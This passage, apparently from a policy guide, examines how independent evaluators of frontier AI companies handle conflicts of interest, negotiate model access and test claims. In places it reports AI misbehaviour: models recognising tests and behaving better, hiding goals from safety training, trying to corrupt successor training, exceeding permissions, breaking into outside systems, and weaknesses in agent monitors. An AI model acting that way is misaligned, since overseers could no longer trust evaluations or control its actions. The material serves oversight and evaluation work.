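Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes a much more commercial arrangement. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead a team that attacks Anthropic's models to find weaknesses, assesses whether they behave as intended, and tests their safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in capacity for this kind of work. Accenture's share is its own money, not a fee for the evaluations.

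Anthropic will nevertheless pay for the evaluation directly. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company acknowledged that pooled or government funding would be better, and said it was paying because neither existed yet. That is a fair reason for a temporary arrangement, but it would be more convincing if Anthropic set an end date or committed to moving the same money into a pooled fund once one opens.

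The fee may be the smaller problem, because Accenture is also Anthropic's customer and sales partner. In December 2025 the two companies announced a joint business group built around Claude, Anthropic's model. They planned to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on Claude and to give tens of thousands of developers access to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Stanciuc reports that Accenture is the largest user of Claude Code. If Accenture's evaluators found a serious flaw in Claude, they would be criticising a product that their colleagues recommend to clients. The ban on other significant business in the Forum's letter would rule out this combination.

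Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture has revenue of about $70 billion a year, so it can probably afford to lose Anthropic's fees. It is harder to tell whether Accenture depends on Anthropic operationally, because so many of its developers use Claude Code. The same question applies to METR, because its engineers receive free tokens.

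Accenture can provide more staff than METR can. Anthropic has also appointed METR and SecureBio, and officials should give most weight to conclusions that evaluators with different conflicts of interest reach separately. If only Accenture has examined a safeguard, officials have good reason to ask for the underlying evidence, because Accenture has a commercial interest in Claude.

### A trial with pollution auditors

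An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat provides evidence on what happens when a company chooses and pays its own examiner. The law there required many industrial plants to hire a private auditor to measure their pollution and report to the state regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the regulator's help.

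The researchers took 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly chose 233 for the new system, leaving the others to hire auditors as before. They assigned auditors to the chosen plants at random, so a plant could no longer look for a lenient one. These auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent engineers then revisited a random sample of plants and repeated the measurements. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the engineers'.

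Under the old system, auditors commonly reported readings just below the legal limit. For particulates, they reported that 7% of plants broke the limit, when the true figure was 59%. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading complied. The plants then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, a modest fall relative to the normal variation between plants. The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully under the new one, which suggests that the terms of the work mattered more than the auditors' character.

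The trial tested these changes as a package, so it cannot show how much random assignment would have achieved without re-checks, or central payment without random assignment. This matters for AI because most current proposals would adopt only one or two of these changes.

The finding about choice and payment is the part most likely to apply elsewhere, because an auditor who needs repeat business has a reason to please the client in any industry. It applies most directly to Accenture, which Anthropic both chose and pays, and less strongly to METR, which Anthropic chose but which takes no fee.

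Random assignment would be harder to copy in AI, which has a handful of companies and a small number of evaluators with different skills. Gujarat had hundreds of plants and many auditors who could do the same job, but a biosecurity group can't stand in for a group that studies deception. A central body that assigned and paid evaluators might instead rotate two or three qualified teams within each subject.

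Re-checks would also be weaker for AI than for pollution. A pollutant has a legal limit and an agreed method of measurement, and a second engineer can measure it again. A second AI team could repeat a test on the same version of a model, which would help to catch careless or dishonest reporting. But a model that recognises the test may mislead two honest teams in the same way, and there is often no agreed limit for judging the result.

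The plants probably cut their pollution because accurate reports went to a regulator that could impose heavy penalties, including closure. Few governments have comparable powers over AI models. Better funding rules could therefore make AI evaluations more honest without much changing what companies do, at least until an agency can act on the reports.

### Offices, marriages and job offers

Influence can also pass through friendships and careers. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 AI policy experts about regulatory capture, in which an industry bends regulation towards private interests at the public's expense. Experts in 15 interviews identified agenda-setting as a channel of industry influence, and 10 mentioned influence over academics. Seven mentioned the status people attach to industry figures. Wei and colleagues class this as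 cultural capture, along with shared backgrounds and personal networks.

One interview study defines capture as requiring both industry influence and a policy that harms the public, so personal ties alone are not enough. Most interviewees did not think that US policy on general-purpose AI was captured in early 2024, though many were worried about the level of industry influence.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, named METR as an example in the September call for embedded evaluators and compared such teams to the supervisors who work inside banks. The harshest response came from SE Gyges, who writes a newsletter on AI. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is too close to Anthropic, too small and too easy to remove.

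METR discloses that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies. It also works from Constellation, a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit. Accountants generally could not audit people they had lived with or dated, and the same problem would arise if their managers had such a history with the client's managers.

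Gyges then examines METR's funding links to Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work whose main donors have invested in Anthropic. Its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president, Daniela Amodei. Coefficient Giving supported the Alignment Research Center, from which METR separated. More recently, METR received $10 million from a programme that Coefficient Giving had funded at the RAND Corporation, a think tank. Gyges suspects that everyone expected the money to reach METR but concedes that this cannot be proved.

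METR has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. Unlike a bank supervisor, who works for the state, METR has access only as long as Anthropic allows it.

The objection about authority is correct, but it also applies to Accenture and any other evaluator working by invitation, so it supports legislation rather than a different evaluator. The objection about numbers is partly right. An examiner can sample decisions and records without watching every employee, but 35 people cannot sample much at several companies at once. Amodei made the comparison with a bank supervisor, and METR had earlier said that it should not be considered an auditor.

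The funding chain is weak evidence of influence by Anthropic, since the money passed through two organisations and RAND could have had its own reasons for the grant. The social ties are more serious, because METR disclosed them and they affect the people who do the work. Gyges praises METR's candour about these ties, but readers still can't tell whether a friend of an Anthropic employee wrote a particular conclusion. METR could address this by publishing, for each assessment, how many team members had close ties to the company and which parts they worked on.

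An investigator's marriage has drawn similar criticism. Curi reported that one of the lead outside investigators of the incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher and former government official who recently joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. A METR spokesperson replied that Christiano joined after the investigation had ended. This timing answers the criticism if neither spouse expected the appointment during the investigation. If investigators had been required to report a spouse's possible appointments, nobody would have had to ask about this afterwards.

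People also move between AI companies and the organisations that evaluate them. Curi mentions an Anthropic employee who had recently left for METR. AI companies and safety officials reply that the research community has always been small and that former employees are well suited to judging these models. Both points are true, but an evaluator may have helped to build the model they are now examining, or may hope to return to the company that made it.

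Bak-Coleman shows how the AI Evaluator Forum's standard handles such moves. AEF-1's checklist asks whether evaluation staff simultaneously work for the company or its direct competitors. It has no question about people who left last month or who are discussing a job. Bak-Coleman gives several cases:

- One evaluator on METR's assessment of AI research at Anthropic was in talks with Anthropic about a job. The checklist answer on simultaneous employment was still "No".
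- Tom Cunningham left OpenAI for METR and contributed to a report that covered OpenAI. The report's checklist did not mention the recent job.
- Luke Hewitt consulted for OpenAI on the risks of AI persuasion and is a listed contributor to its report on the model GPT-4o. Hewitt later co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated the same model.

These cases show that the standard is looser than ordinary scientific practice. The journal *PNAS*, for instance, asks authors to declare competing interests from the previous 48 months. None of the cases shows that anyone changed a finding, and METR told readers about the job talks in its own disclosures, which are Bak-Coleman's source for them.

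The same gap exists for ownership. AEF-1 bars the examined company from controlling the evaluator, but does not expressly forbid a competitor from doing so. Anthropic invested in the research company Goodfire in April 2025, and in November 2026 OpenAI named Goodfire as one of its embedded assessors. If Anthropic still holds that stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not necessarily prevent the work. A competitor's stake could make an evaluator too harsh, which would mislead officials just as leniency would.

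Many of these organisations also share the philosophy of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. Many of its members consider AI a threat to human survival. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) describes how the movement's donors helped most of the Forum's members to grow, and points out that the same people sit on several boards. Rajiv Dattani, for example, is on METR's board, was its chief operating officer and earlier advised Transluce as it was starting up.

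Some critics conclude from this that the movement makes evaluators soft on companies, particularly Anthropic, where people from the same circles hold senior positions. Others conclude that it makes evaluators exaggerate the danger of AI. An evaluator could have both biases, being generous about one company's conduct and alarmist about the technology. Officials can test for the first by checking whether the evaluator treats companies differently on the same evidence, and for the second by checking whether its past warnings came true.

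### Placing staff in government

Some organisations lend staff to governments, or run fellowships that pay for specialists to work in a ministry or a legislator's office. This is one of the quickest ways for a government to get technical help. It also lets a donor's money reach the people who write policy.

The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) describes how Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) lent Ben Buchanan to the White House. Jason Matheny, CSET's founding director, held senior White House posts from March 2021 to June 2022. While there, he recruited Buchanan under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, which allows universities and non-profits to lend staff to the federal government. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary, and the government reimbursed it every month.

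Open Philanthropy gave CSET $97 million between 2019 and 2021, nearly all of CSET's funding. The main donors to Open Philanthropy are Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna. Moskovitz was also a major investor in Anthropic's first funding round, which raised $124 million in early 2021. Buchanan went on to help design limits on advanced chip exports to China that Anthropic later urged the Trump administration to keep. In 2024 Senator Ted Cruz complained that AI fellows might be shaping policy to benefit their organisations' funders.

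Buchanan replied that he had followed all legal and ethics rules, had answered only to President Biden and senior White House staff, and had worked throughout his career to keep the United States ahead of China in AI. He also noted that President Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts. The Washington Examiner itself acknowledges that donors often support people who already agree with them. Anthropic's letter about the export controls came in 2025, years after Buchanan was recruited, and many people supported the controls on national security grounds. The records show shared funders and opinions, but not that Moskovitz or Anthropic directed the policy.

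Officials also risk counting the same opinion several times. Matheny now runs RAND, whose programme funded METR with money from Coefficient Giving. An official might hear from a former CSET researcher in the White House, a RAND analyst and a METR evaluator, and take their agreement as confirmation from three independent organisations. All three may be right, but the official should know that these organisations have shared a major funder.

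In 2025, Moskovitz moved his stake in Anthropic, reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest. This removed much of his personal interest in the company. But while the charity holds the shares, it has more to give away when Anthropic does well, so its grantees should disclose that connection too.

### Rules an organisation can adopt

Safeguards for independence should start with the board, which hires the director and settles the hardest conflicts of interest. An organisation can go further than the Forum's ban on company control by requiring that most directors have no job or shares in a frontier company, have no close relative working at one, and do not work for a main donor. Some directors should come from fields with longer experience of inspection, such as financial auditing or aviation safety. Directors without conflicts of interest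 should decide disputed cases, since staff cannot easily rule on their own managers. Evaluators that are meant to check one another's work should avoid sharing directors.

Bans on equity can be hard to apply. A former company employee may own shares that make up most of their wealth and that they can't readily sell. A blind trust doesn't help much, since the owner knows what went into it. The cleanest rule is that staff can't work on that company or its competitors until they have sold the shares. The rule should cover spouses and dependants. Bak-Coleman criticises AEF-1 because an evaluator could give shares to a sister without failing the checklist, so the rule should also cover recent gifts to relatives.

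Recusal keeps a person with a conflict of interest out of a decision, but they can still contribute their expertise. Bak-Coleman cites the American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology, which let panel members with relevant industry ties join a discussion but not vote on the recommendations those ties affect. An AI evaluator could likewise let a former Anthropic engineer explain how a system works and have someone else write the conclusion.

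The conflict-of-interest policy should also cover friendships. Open Philanthropy has treated it as a possible conflict when an employee investigates a grant to a friend or romantic partner, which suggests that a small field can have such rules and still function. If recusals leave too few people, the evaluator can bring in an outside reviewer to approve the conclusions.

Cooling-off periods have to cover moves both to and from frontier companies. New recruits from a frontier company might spend a year or two working only on other companies. A four-year exclusion to match the disclosure period at *PNAS* would probably deprive the organisation of too much expertise in a field that changes this fast. Staff who start discussing a job with a company they are examining should tell a manager at once and leave the project.

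Stopping evaluators from joining a company afterwards is more difficult. California, where many of these organisations work, voids most contracts that prevent people from taking a new job. Under American audit law, if a company hires a member of its audit team into a top financial post within a year, the audit firm can no longer audit it. A similar rule for AI would give both sides a reason to wait, though a company could abuse it by hiring one evaluator to get rid of the whole team. An exception for hires that the evaluator's organisation opposed would reduce that risk.

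Disclosing conflicts of interest helps readers decide how much weight to give a report. The disclosure is most useful in the report itself, with amounts and dates, because few officials will search an organisation's website for its policy. It should cover cash, free tokens for AI models, major donors and their known stakes, recent and prospective jobs, and who withdrew from which decisions. The policy can be short, as Bak-Coleman notes that the rules most medical journals follow fit on about a page.

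Finally, an evaluator needs enough money to carry on after a company shuts it out. An organisation of 35 people that spends $400,000 a year per person, including overheads, would need $14 million for a year's reserve, and more if it relied on free tokens that it would then have to buy. Donors often dislike idle money, so founders should explain at the outset that the reserve allows the evaluator to refuse a bad contract or publish an unwelcome result. The reserve would pay for work on public models and for staff to look for another partner, but it could not buy access to an unreleased model.

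## Negotiating access to models, records and staff

Only the company that trained an unreleased model can let an outsider test it, and the two sides usually settle the terms in a private contract. Developers that sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice promise outside evaluators "sufficient access, information, time and resources". AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard, calls for "sufficient technical access" to assess whatever the evaluator is testing. But *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) found no agreed definition of "sufficient". An evaluator therefore has to decide which question it needs to answer, then ask for the specific access needed to answer it.

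*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into the model, information about the model, and time. Evaluators often get little of any of the three. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute, for example, had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Evaluators with a month can build their own tests, fix the ones that fail and run them again.

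Charnock and colleagues also define three access levels. At AL1, the evaluator can send the model questions and read its answers, with little background information. AL2 adds a partial view of the model's internal workings and substantial documentation, and AL3 gives full access to the internals and comprehensive records. These levels describe what an evaluator can see, whereas the AI Assurance Levels that Brundage and colleagues propose describe how far a reader can rely on an audit.

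### What each kind of access can answer

Three levels are too coarse for a contract, which should list each item separately. The table lists kinds of access from least to most intrusive.

| Access | Question it helps to answer | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | How does the released product behave for an ordinary user? | Almost nothing that customers cannot already see |
| Pre-deployment access | Does the model have a dangerous ability that should delay its release? | The model's existence, abilities and likely release date |
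| Version with safeguards removed | What could the model do for someone who got past its safeguards? | A tool that could help an attacker, and knowledge of how the safeguards fail |
| Visible reasoning | Did the model fail a task, refuse it or hold back? | Text that a rival could use to copy the model's abilities |
| White-box access | Do the model's internal workings match its outward behaviour? | The weights and design, which a thief could use to run or rebuild the model |
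| Internal documents | Do the company's records support its public claims? | Training methods, security arrangements and embarrassing facts |
| Staff interviews | How do people make decisions in practice, and what do the documents leave out? | Trade secrets, and the identity of staff who criticise the company |
| Embedding | What happens during training and internal use, before there is a finished model? | Potentially all of the above |

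A test of the public product measures the model's ability and the strength of its safeguards together. Charnock and colleagues point out that the safeguards can hide the ability, and that limits on customers' use may leave too few results for reliable statistics. An evaluator who has the model with and without safeguards can assess its ability and its safeguards separately. Suppose the unprotected version gives correct instructions for a dangerous procedure in 60 of 100 attempts, and the protected version in two. The model has the ability, so the case for releasing it depends on the safeguards.

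Visible reasoning, or chain of thought, is the text a model writes while it works towards an answer. It can show an evaluator that a model failed a task because it declined to try. According to Charnock and colleagues, evaluators with AL1 access sometimes get this text, while Hurel and colleagues place the raw text at AL2. An evaluator who negotiated for "AL1" might therefore receive the reasoning from one company but not another. Asking for the raw reasoning by name is safer, because some companies provide only a summary.

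At AL2, an evaluator may see log-probabilities, which show how much probability the model assigned to each possible next word or part of a word. These make test results less noisy, but researchers have also used them to work out details of a model's size and design. Full white-box access covers the weights, the activations (the internal signals a model produces as it runs) and the ability to retrain the model.

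Evaluators can learn about the company from documents and interviews. When METR reviewed Anthropic's report on sabotage risk in 2025, Anthropic gave it existing internal materials, answered its questions in writing, and let it interview key employees. METR still had to assume on many points that Anthropic was answering in good faith. An evaluator can rely less on the company's good faith by asking for the original record behind an answer, or by asking people in different teams the same question.

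In early 2026 one METR staff member spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. Documents describing how those systems were supposed to work would probably not have revealed them.

Embedding extends this kind of work to all of a model's development. Apollo Research argues that some of the worst risks arise while a company uses a model internally, when a misaligned model might try to corrupt its successor's training. Other risks depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every place it uses the model. An evaluator who arrives a week before release will struggle to examine either kind of risk.

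### Apollo Research's case for white-box access

Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) starts from the problem that a model may behave better when it recognises a test. Evaluators can catch this in the model's written reasoning only if the model writes down its suspicion. Anthropic examined the internal workings of its model Mythos Preview and found signs that the model suspected a test in 6.5% of cases. The model mentioned the suspicion in only 0.8%, so an evaluator who could read only the reasoning would have missed most of the cases Anthropic found.

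Apollo also argues that safety training can stop a model from expressing a harmful goal without removing the goal. The model's activations may then show signs of the goal even when its answers do not, because training changes a model's output more easily than its internal signals. Anthropic has gone further and suppressed the signals associated with recognising a test to see whether its models then behaved worse, an experiment that outside evaluators usually cannot repeat.

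Apollo wants evaluators to have, at minimum, the model's raw reasoning and activations, versions with reduced safeguards, and the ability to retrain the model. It also proposes parity, meaning that outside evaluators should get access equivalent to what the company's own testers used, unless the company can show that the evaluators don't need it. Parity is the more useful demand in a negotiation because nobody has to define "sufficient" access first, but it works less well with a company that does little testing of its own.

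Apollo has an interest in this argument, since it sells evaluations and specialises in model deception, the subject for which white-box access matters most. An evaluator testing whether a model can help someone make a pathogen might learn more from a version without safeguards and an extra month. Charnock and colleagues suggest that AL1 may be enough for a minor update to an existing model. The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, ran a project on access. Its *Key Takeaways on the Challenges in Frontier AI Governance* reports that participants agreed that testing through an ordinary interface is no longer adequate for the most advanced models. Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, contributed to the project, so its conclusion is not entirely independent support.

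Companies limit access for several reasons. Hurel and colleagues describe companies' fear that criminals or foreign states could exploit an evaluator's access to steal a model or tamper with it. Charnock and colleagues add that supervising outsiders takes up staff time and that a long evaluation can interfere with a release date. These reasons do not apply equally to every request. The risk of theft is a strong argument against giving an evaluator a copy of the weights, but a much weaker one against letting someone read a safety document in the company's office.

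### Securing deeper access

Hurel and colleagues consulted 39 experts, including staff from AI companies and evaluators, for a study that Google supported. They identified seven kinds of security risk. An outsider might steal the model, reconstruct its abilities, tamper with it or learn how to get round its safeguards. Someone might also expose information by accident, steal an evaluator's login details, or use access that should have ended with the evaluation. The last three can happen even when the evaluator is honest, and most large organisations already know how to guard against them.

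Charnock and colleagues think companies can probably manage the risks with technical tools and with methods from other industries. A company can let evaluators analyse a model's internals through a controlled interface, so that the weights never leave its computers. It can issue accounts that expire automatically, limit each person to the files they need, and log who opened what. It can provide a supervised reading room for sensitive documents. Non-disclosure agreements cover what evaluators remember.

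Secure enclaves, like the one AVERI used to test a small Google model, could in principle protect both sides' secrets. But they still require everyone to be online at the same time, and they need to become more efficient before they can handle very large computations. For now, a controlled interface on the company's own computers is more practical for a frontier model.

A company that logs every file an evaluator opens can use the logs to infer what the evaluator suspects and prepare its response. Evaluators should raise this problem before they sign. The contract could give the logs to the company's security staff and bar the teams under examination from reading them, except during an investigation of a leak.

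An evaluator's security matters too, because working with several companies makes it an attractive target. METR (2026) reported that in March attackers stole a key to its account for running public models and used up a substantial amount of credit. In May attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near-misses and spent more on security.

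METR's *How We Protect Confidential Information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. This limits the damage from a careless conversation but leaves fewer colleagues able to check the work. An evaluator should therefore ask the company to clear at least one reviewer from outside the project team.

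### A negotiating list

The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter of September 18, 2026 sets five conditions for embedding evaluators. They cover independence, a range of viewpoints, transparency, protection from retaliation, and access equivalent to that of a company's own highly privileged employees. Several signatories work for evaluators, so the letter is partly a bid for better terms. But Geoffrey Hinton and Arvind Narayanan, who disagree about how dangerous AI is, both signed it. Together with AEF-1, it gives an evaluator a starting point for the following terms:

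- Scope: The contract should name the models, records and incidents that the evaluator will examine, along with the software that connects a model to its tools. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face made the case for including this software in remarks reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). With better software, Solaiman said, a weaker model can outperform a stronger one.
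- Duration: The evaluator needs a start date, a minimum number of working days with an unchanged version of the model, and a right to return if the company changes it. Without an unchanged version, nobody can repeat a disputed test.
- Methods: The evaluator should choose its own tests. The company can reasonably object to a method that would endanger customers or security, but it should put the objection in writing so that the evaluator can report it.
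- Confidentiality: The AI Evaluator Forum would let companies remove only material that affects critical interests such as security, privacy and intellectual property, and would put a time limit on the process. The evaluator should also secure the right to publish the contract's main terms and describe the access it received.
- Contact with the board: The letter calls for "prompt and unfiltered communication" with directors. An evaluator should ask for a named director and a deadline for a reply, because the managers who receive a warning may be the people who want to release the model.
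- Retaliation: The company should promise not to sue over reasonable methods or unflattering conclusions. An evaluator that relies on a company's free tokens should also ask for notice before the company withdraws them.
- Ending the arrangement: The company should have to give notice and written reasons. The evaluator should be able to announce that its access has ended and publish the work it has finished.

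The letter's conditions do not directly cover termination, which is a serious gap. A company that cannot edit a report may still be able to end the evaluator's access before the report is finished. Two or three months' notice would at least let the evaluator complete its current assessment.

An evaluator will rarely get everything it asks for and must decide what to give up. It can usually accept a narrower scope if it can tell readers how narrow the scope was. It should refuse a contract that prevents it from describing its access, because readers cannot take into account limits they do not know about.

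In the condition on viewpoints, the signatories want companies to admit several evaluators and let them explain how their conclusions differ from each other's and from those of the company's staff. If two evaluators received different access, comparing their reports could also show officials what the evaluator with less access missed.

### METR's place inside Anthropic

On September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei promised that independent evaluators would work inside Anthropic permanently, with the same access as its own risk-assessment teams. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, reported that evaluators would also have the right to publish without Anthropic's editorial control. On October 15, Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team "employee-like access".

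Anthropic gave METR's six-person team company equipment, a workspace and access to internal tools, and encouraged its own staff to share information with the team as they would with a colleague working on the same risks. The six work under an enforceable contract and keep their work separate from the rest of METR, including colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, by the Japanese journalist 春夏冬 (2026), describes the terms in detail.

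Anthropic withholds a few kinds of information, including customer data, legally privileged material and the architecture of its models. It argues that architecture is rarely relevant to risk and that a leak would be damaging, since evaluators also work with its competitors. Staff can share architectural details if they are highly relevant and the company explicitly approves. Anthropic's exclusions are broader than those in the Forum's letter, which makes exceptions only for sensitive data about customers and other third parties. Withholding architecture matters most for white-box work, because a model's internal signals are hard to interpret without knowing how the model is built.

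Anthropic sorts its evaluators into three tiers:

| Tier | Information | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | What Anthropic decides a narrow study needs | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| 2 | Broader than tier 1 | No approval needed; Anthropic can require redactions in agreed categories, and the evaluator can say whether they were justified |
| 3 | Similar to an employee's, including a view of training and safeguards | As in tier 2 |

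METR is the only evaluator in tier 3. SecureBio's review of the biological and chemical risks in an earlier Anthropic report shows that an evaluator can obtain extensive evidence even on more restrictive terms. 春夏冬 reports that SecureBio received the unredacted report and 110 pages of extra material, and that Anthropic answered more than 70 further questions over two months. But Anthropic could block publication, so SecureBio had no guarantee that anyone else would learn its conclusions.

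METR's terms remove that veto, but they fall short of Amodei's promise of publication without editorial control. As EconoTimes noted, Anthropic decides whether a passage belongs to a category it can redact. An independent arbitrator would be a better judge, even if the arbitrator had to read the disputed passages in Anthropic's office.

Anthropic's own dates suggest that METR's employee-like access began between September 12 and October 15. By November 5, when METR published two assessments, the access had therefore lasted at least three weeks and probably no more than eight. Some reports had METR staff inside Anthropic for nearly three months by then, which would put the start in early or mid-August, about a month before Amodei made the promise.

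The longer figure may include earlier work under other agreements. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) was part of a separate "high-access assessment", for which Anthropic shared a private version of its August report and extensive other data. That assessment could have started well before October.

The publication terms differed too. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic could redact any non-public information, a much broader right than the one announced in October. A METR review published on October 20 followed still older terms, under which Anthropic could have blocked the whole document. An official reading any of these reports should check which agreement applied to it, since the terms announced in October may not have governed the work.

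### What other companies have promised and delivered

The Forum's letter links to statements in which Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft support outside evaluators. The four assessors that OpenAI signed up in November are Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models. Each receives what its evaluation needs, such as training data, source code, unfinished versions of models and conversations with researchers. This is less than Altman had promised, though Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors.

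Apollo's agreement places six people at OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information but cannot object to a finding simply because it is unfavourable. A fixed project offers less than permanent access, but this one has clear questions and an agreed output.

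Apollo cannot publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, which weakens the staff interviews. If a researcher told Apollo that managers had ignored a warning, Apollo would need OpenAI's confirmation or other evidence, such as a document, to publish the claim. Apollo can still report that OpenAI declined to confirm something, so it should count how often that happens.

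METR's agreement with OpenAI covers the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. Within that run, METR can set its own priorities and methods and search for bad behaviour that OpenAI's tests missed, but it cannot see problems in other runs. Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some findings. Mowshowitz compares this work to contract work, and officials should probably give it less weight as outside scrutiny.

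Before the September promises, Google and Meta had taken part alongside Anthropic and OpenAI in the pilot behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The pilot assessed the companies as a whole as well as their models. Participants shared models and internal information, and METR examined whether AI agents used inside the companies could start operating without human knowledge or permission. METR designed the exercise to be repeated regularly, regardless of when models are released. Repeating it would give officials evidence about models that companies use internally and may never release, without anyone having to be stationed permanently at every company.

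The public statements from Musk, Hassabis and Nadella are harder to connect to any signed agreement to embed evaluators. Officials can check whether a company has kept such a promise by asking for the evaluator's name, the start date and the publication terms. A company that has admitted an evaluator should be able to provide these the same day.

### How far evaluators resemble bank supervisors

Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom bank supervisors station inside the largest banks. A bank knows more about its own risks than any outsider can learn from its published accounts, and the same is true of an AI company. The public may suffer if either misjudges those risks, so an evaluator might need to work inside the company.

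Bank examiners in the United States have legal powers that METR lacks. A bank cannot refuse an examination, and examiners can demand records and question staff under oath. If they find serious problems, their agency can order the bank to change its practices, impose fines and remove executives. Some banks have changed their main supervisor after a poor examination by switching between national and state charters, but they are supervised under either charter, and the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 restricts switching by banks under formal enforcement action. METR can ask Anthropic for a document and report a refusal. Its contract with Anthropic may be enforceable in court, but Anthropic agreed to it voluntarily and may not agree to another.

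Anthropic cites evaluators' work for its competitors as a reason to withhold its architecture, and notes that bank examiners also inspect several institutions. But the law gives examiners access to banks' secrets and punishes improper disclosure, while an evaluator has only a contract and its reputation. A statutory duty of confidentiality, with penalties for leaks, would make it easier for companies to share more information and harder for them to justify withholding it.

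Evaluators such as METR can publish their conclusions, which gives them an advantage over bank supervisors, who generally keep their examination findings confidential. Publication can influence customers, investors and legislators, but it works slowly and depends on someone else deciding to act. If METR found a severe problem the day before a release, it could warn Anthropic's staff but could not stop the release.

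Legal powers don't guarantee good supervision either. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors, who had seen many of the problems but had not forced it to fix them quickly enough. Giving AI evaluators more access and authority would not help much if they were reluctant to use them.

Governments could bring the two arrangements closer without turning METR into a regulator. A law could require the largest developers to admit a qualified evaluator, forbid them from dismissing it without a public agency's consent, and let that agency act on the evaluator's warnings. The evaluator would keep its technical staff and freedom to publish, and the agency could compel developers to comply. Anthropic has set itself a deadline of December 15, 2026 to propose how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence.

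## Testing when the company and the model can affect the result

An evaluator that has secured access still has to produce a finding that officials can use. It can rarely remove the influence of the company or the model on the evidence, so it has to plan for both before testing begins and estimate how much each could have changed the result.

### Checking a claim step by step

Testing starts with a claim that could turn out to be false. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, observes that companies do not make structured, standardised claims about risk that outsiders could confirm or refute. (Ajeya Cotra works at METR but was giving personal views.) "Our model is safe" is too broad to test, but an evaluator can test a narrower statement, such as "when the model writes software for the company's engineers, it exceeds its permissions in fewer than 1% of tasks". The company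 should agree beforehand that this is its claim.

The evaluator then lists the results that would refute the claim. Here they would include repeated violations in testing, a pattern of violations in the logs of real use, and signs that the company's monitoring would have missed them. Writing the list before seeing any results makes it harder for either side to explain away a bad one. The list also shows what access the evaluator needs. If the evaluator cannot check for any of these results, it can review the company's argument but not test the claim.

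Next, the evaluator establishes which version of the model it has. One product name can cover several training snapshots, versions with and without safeguards, and the version customers get. The evaluator should record which of these it received, and with what instructions and tools, and ask the company to state in writing how that version differs from the one in use.

The evaluator counts failures by a rule it wrote before the test. It also reads a sample of runs in full, because automatic scoring can miss a failure or count a broken task against the model.

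Records and interviews can then confirm or contradict the results, and sometimes reveal things the company has missed. By the end of July 2026, Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which its models had broken into outside systems. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), that search relied on AI agents and missed a set of transcripts. Staff found the missing set in August while gathering records for METR, and it contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that the first pass flagged, and found nothing else as serious.

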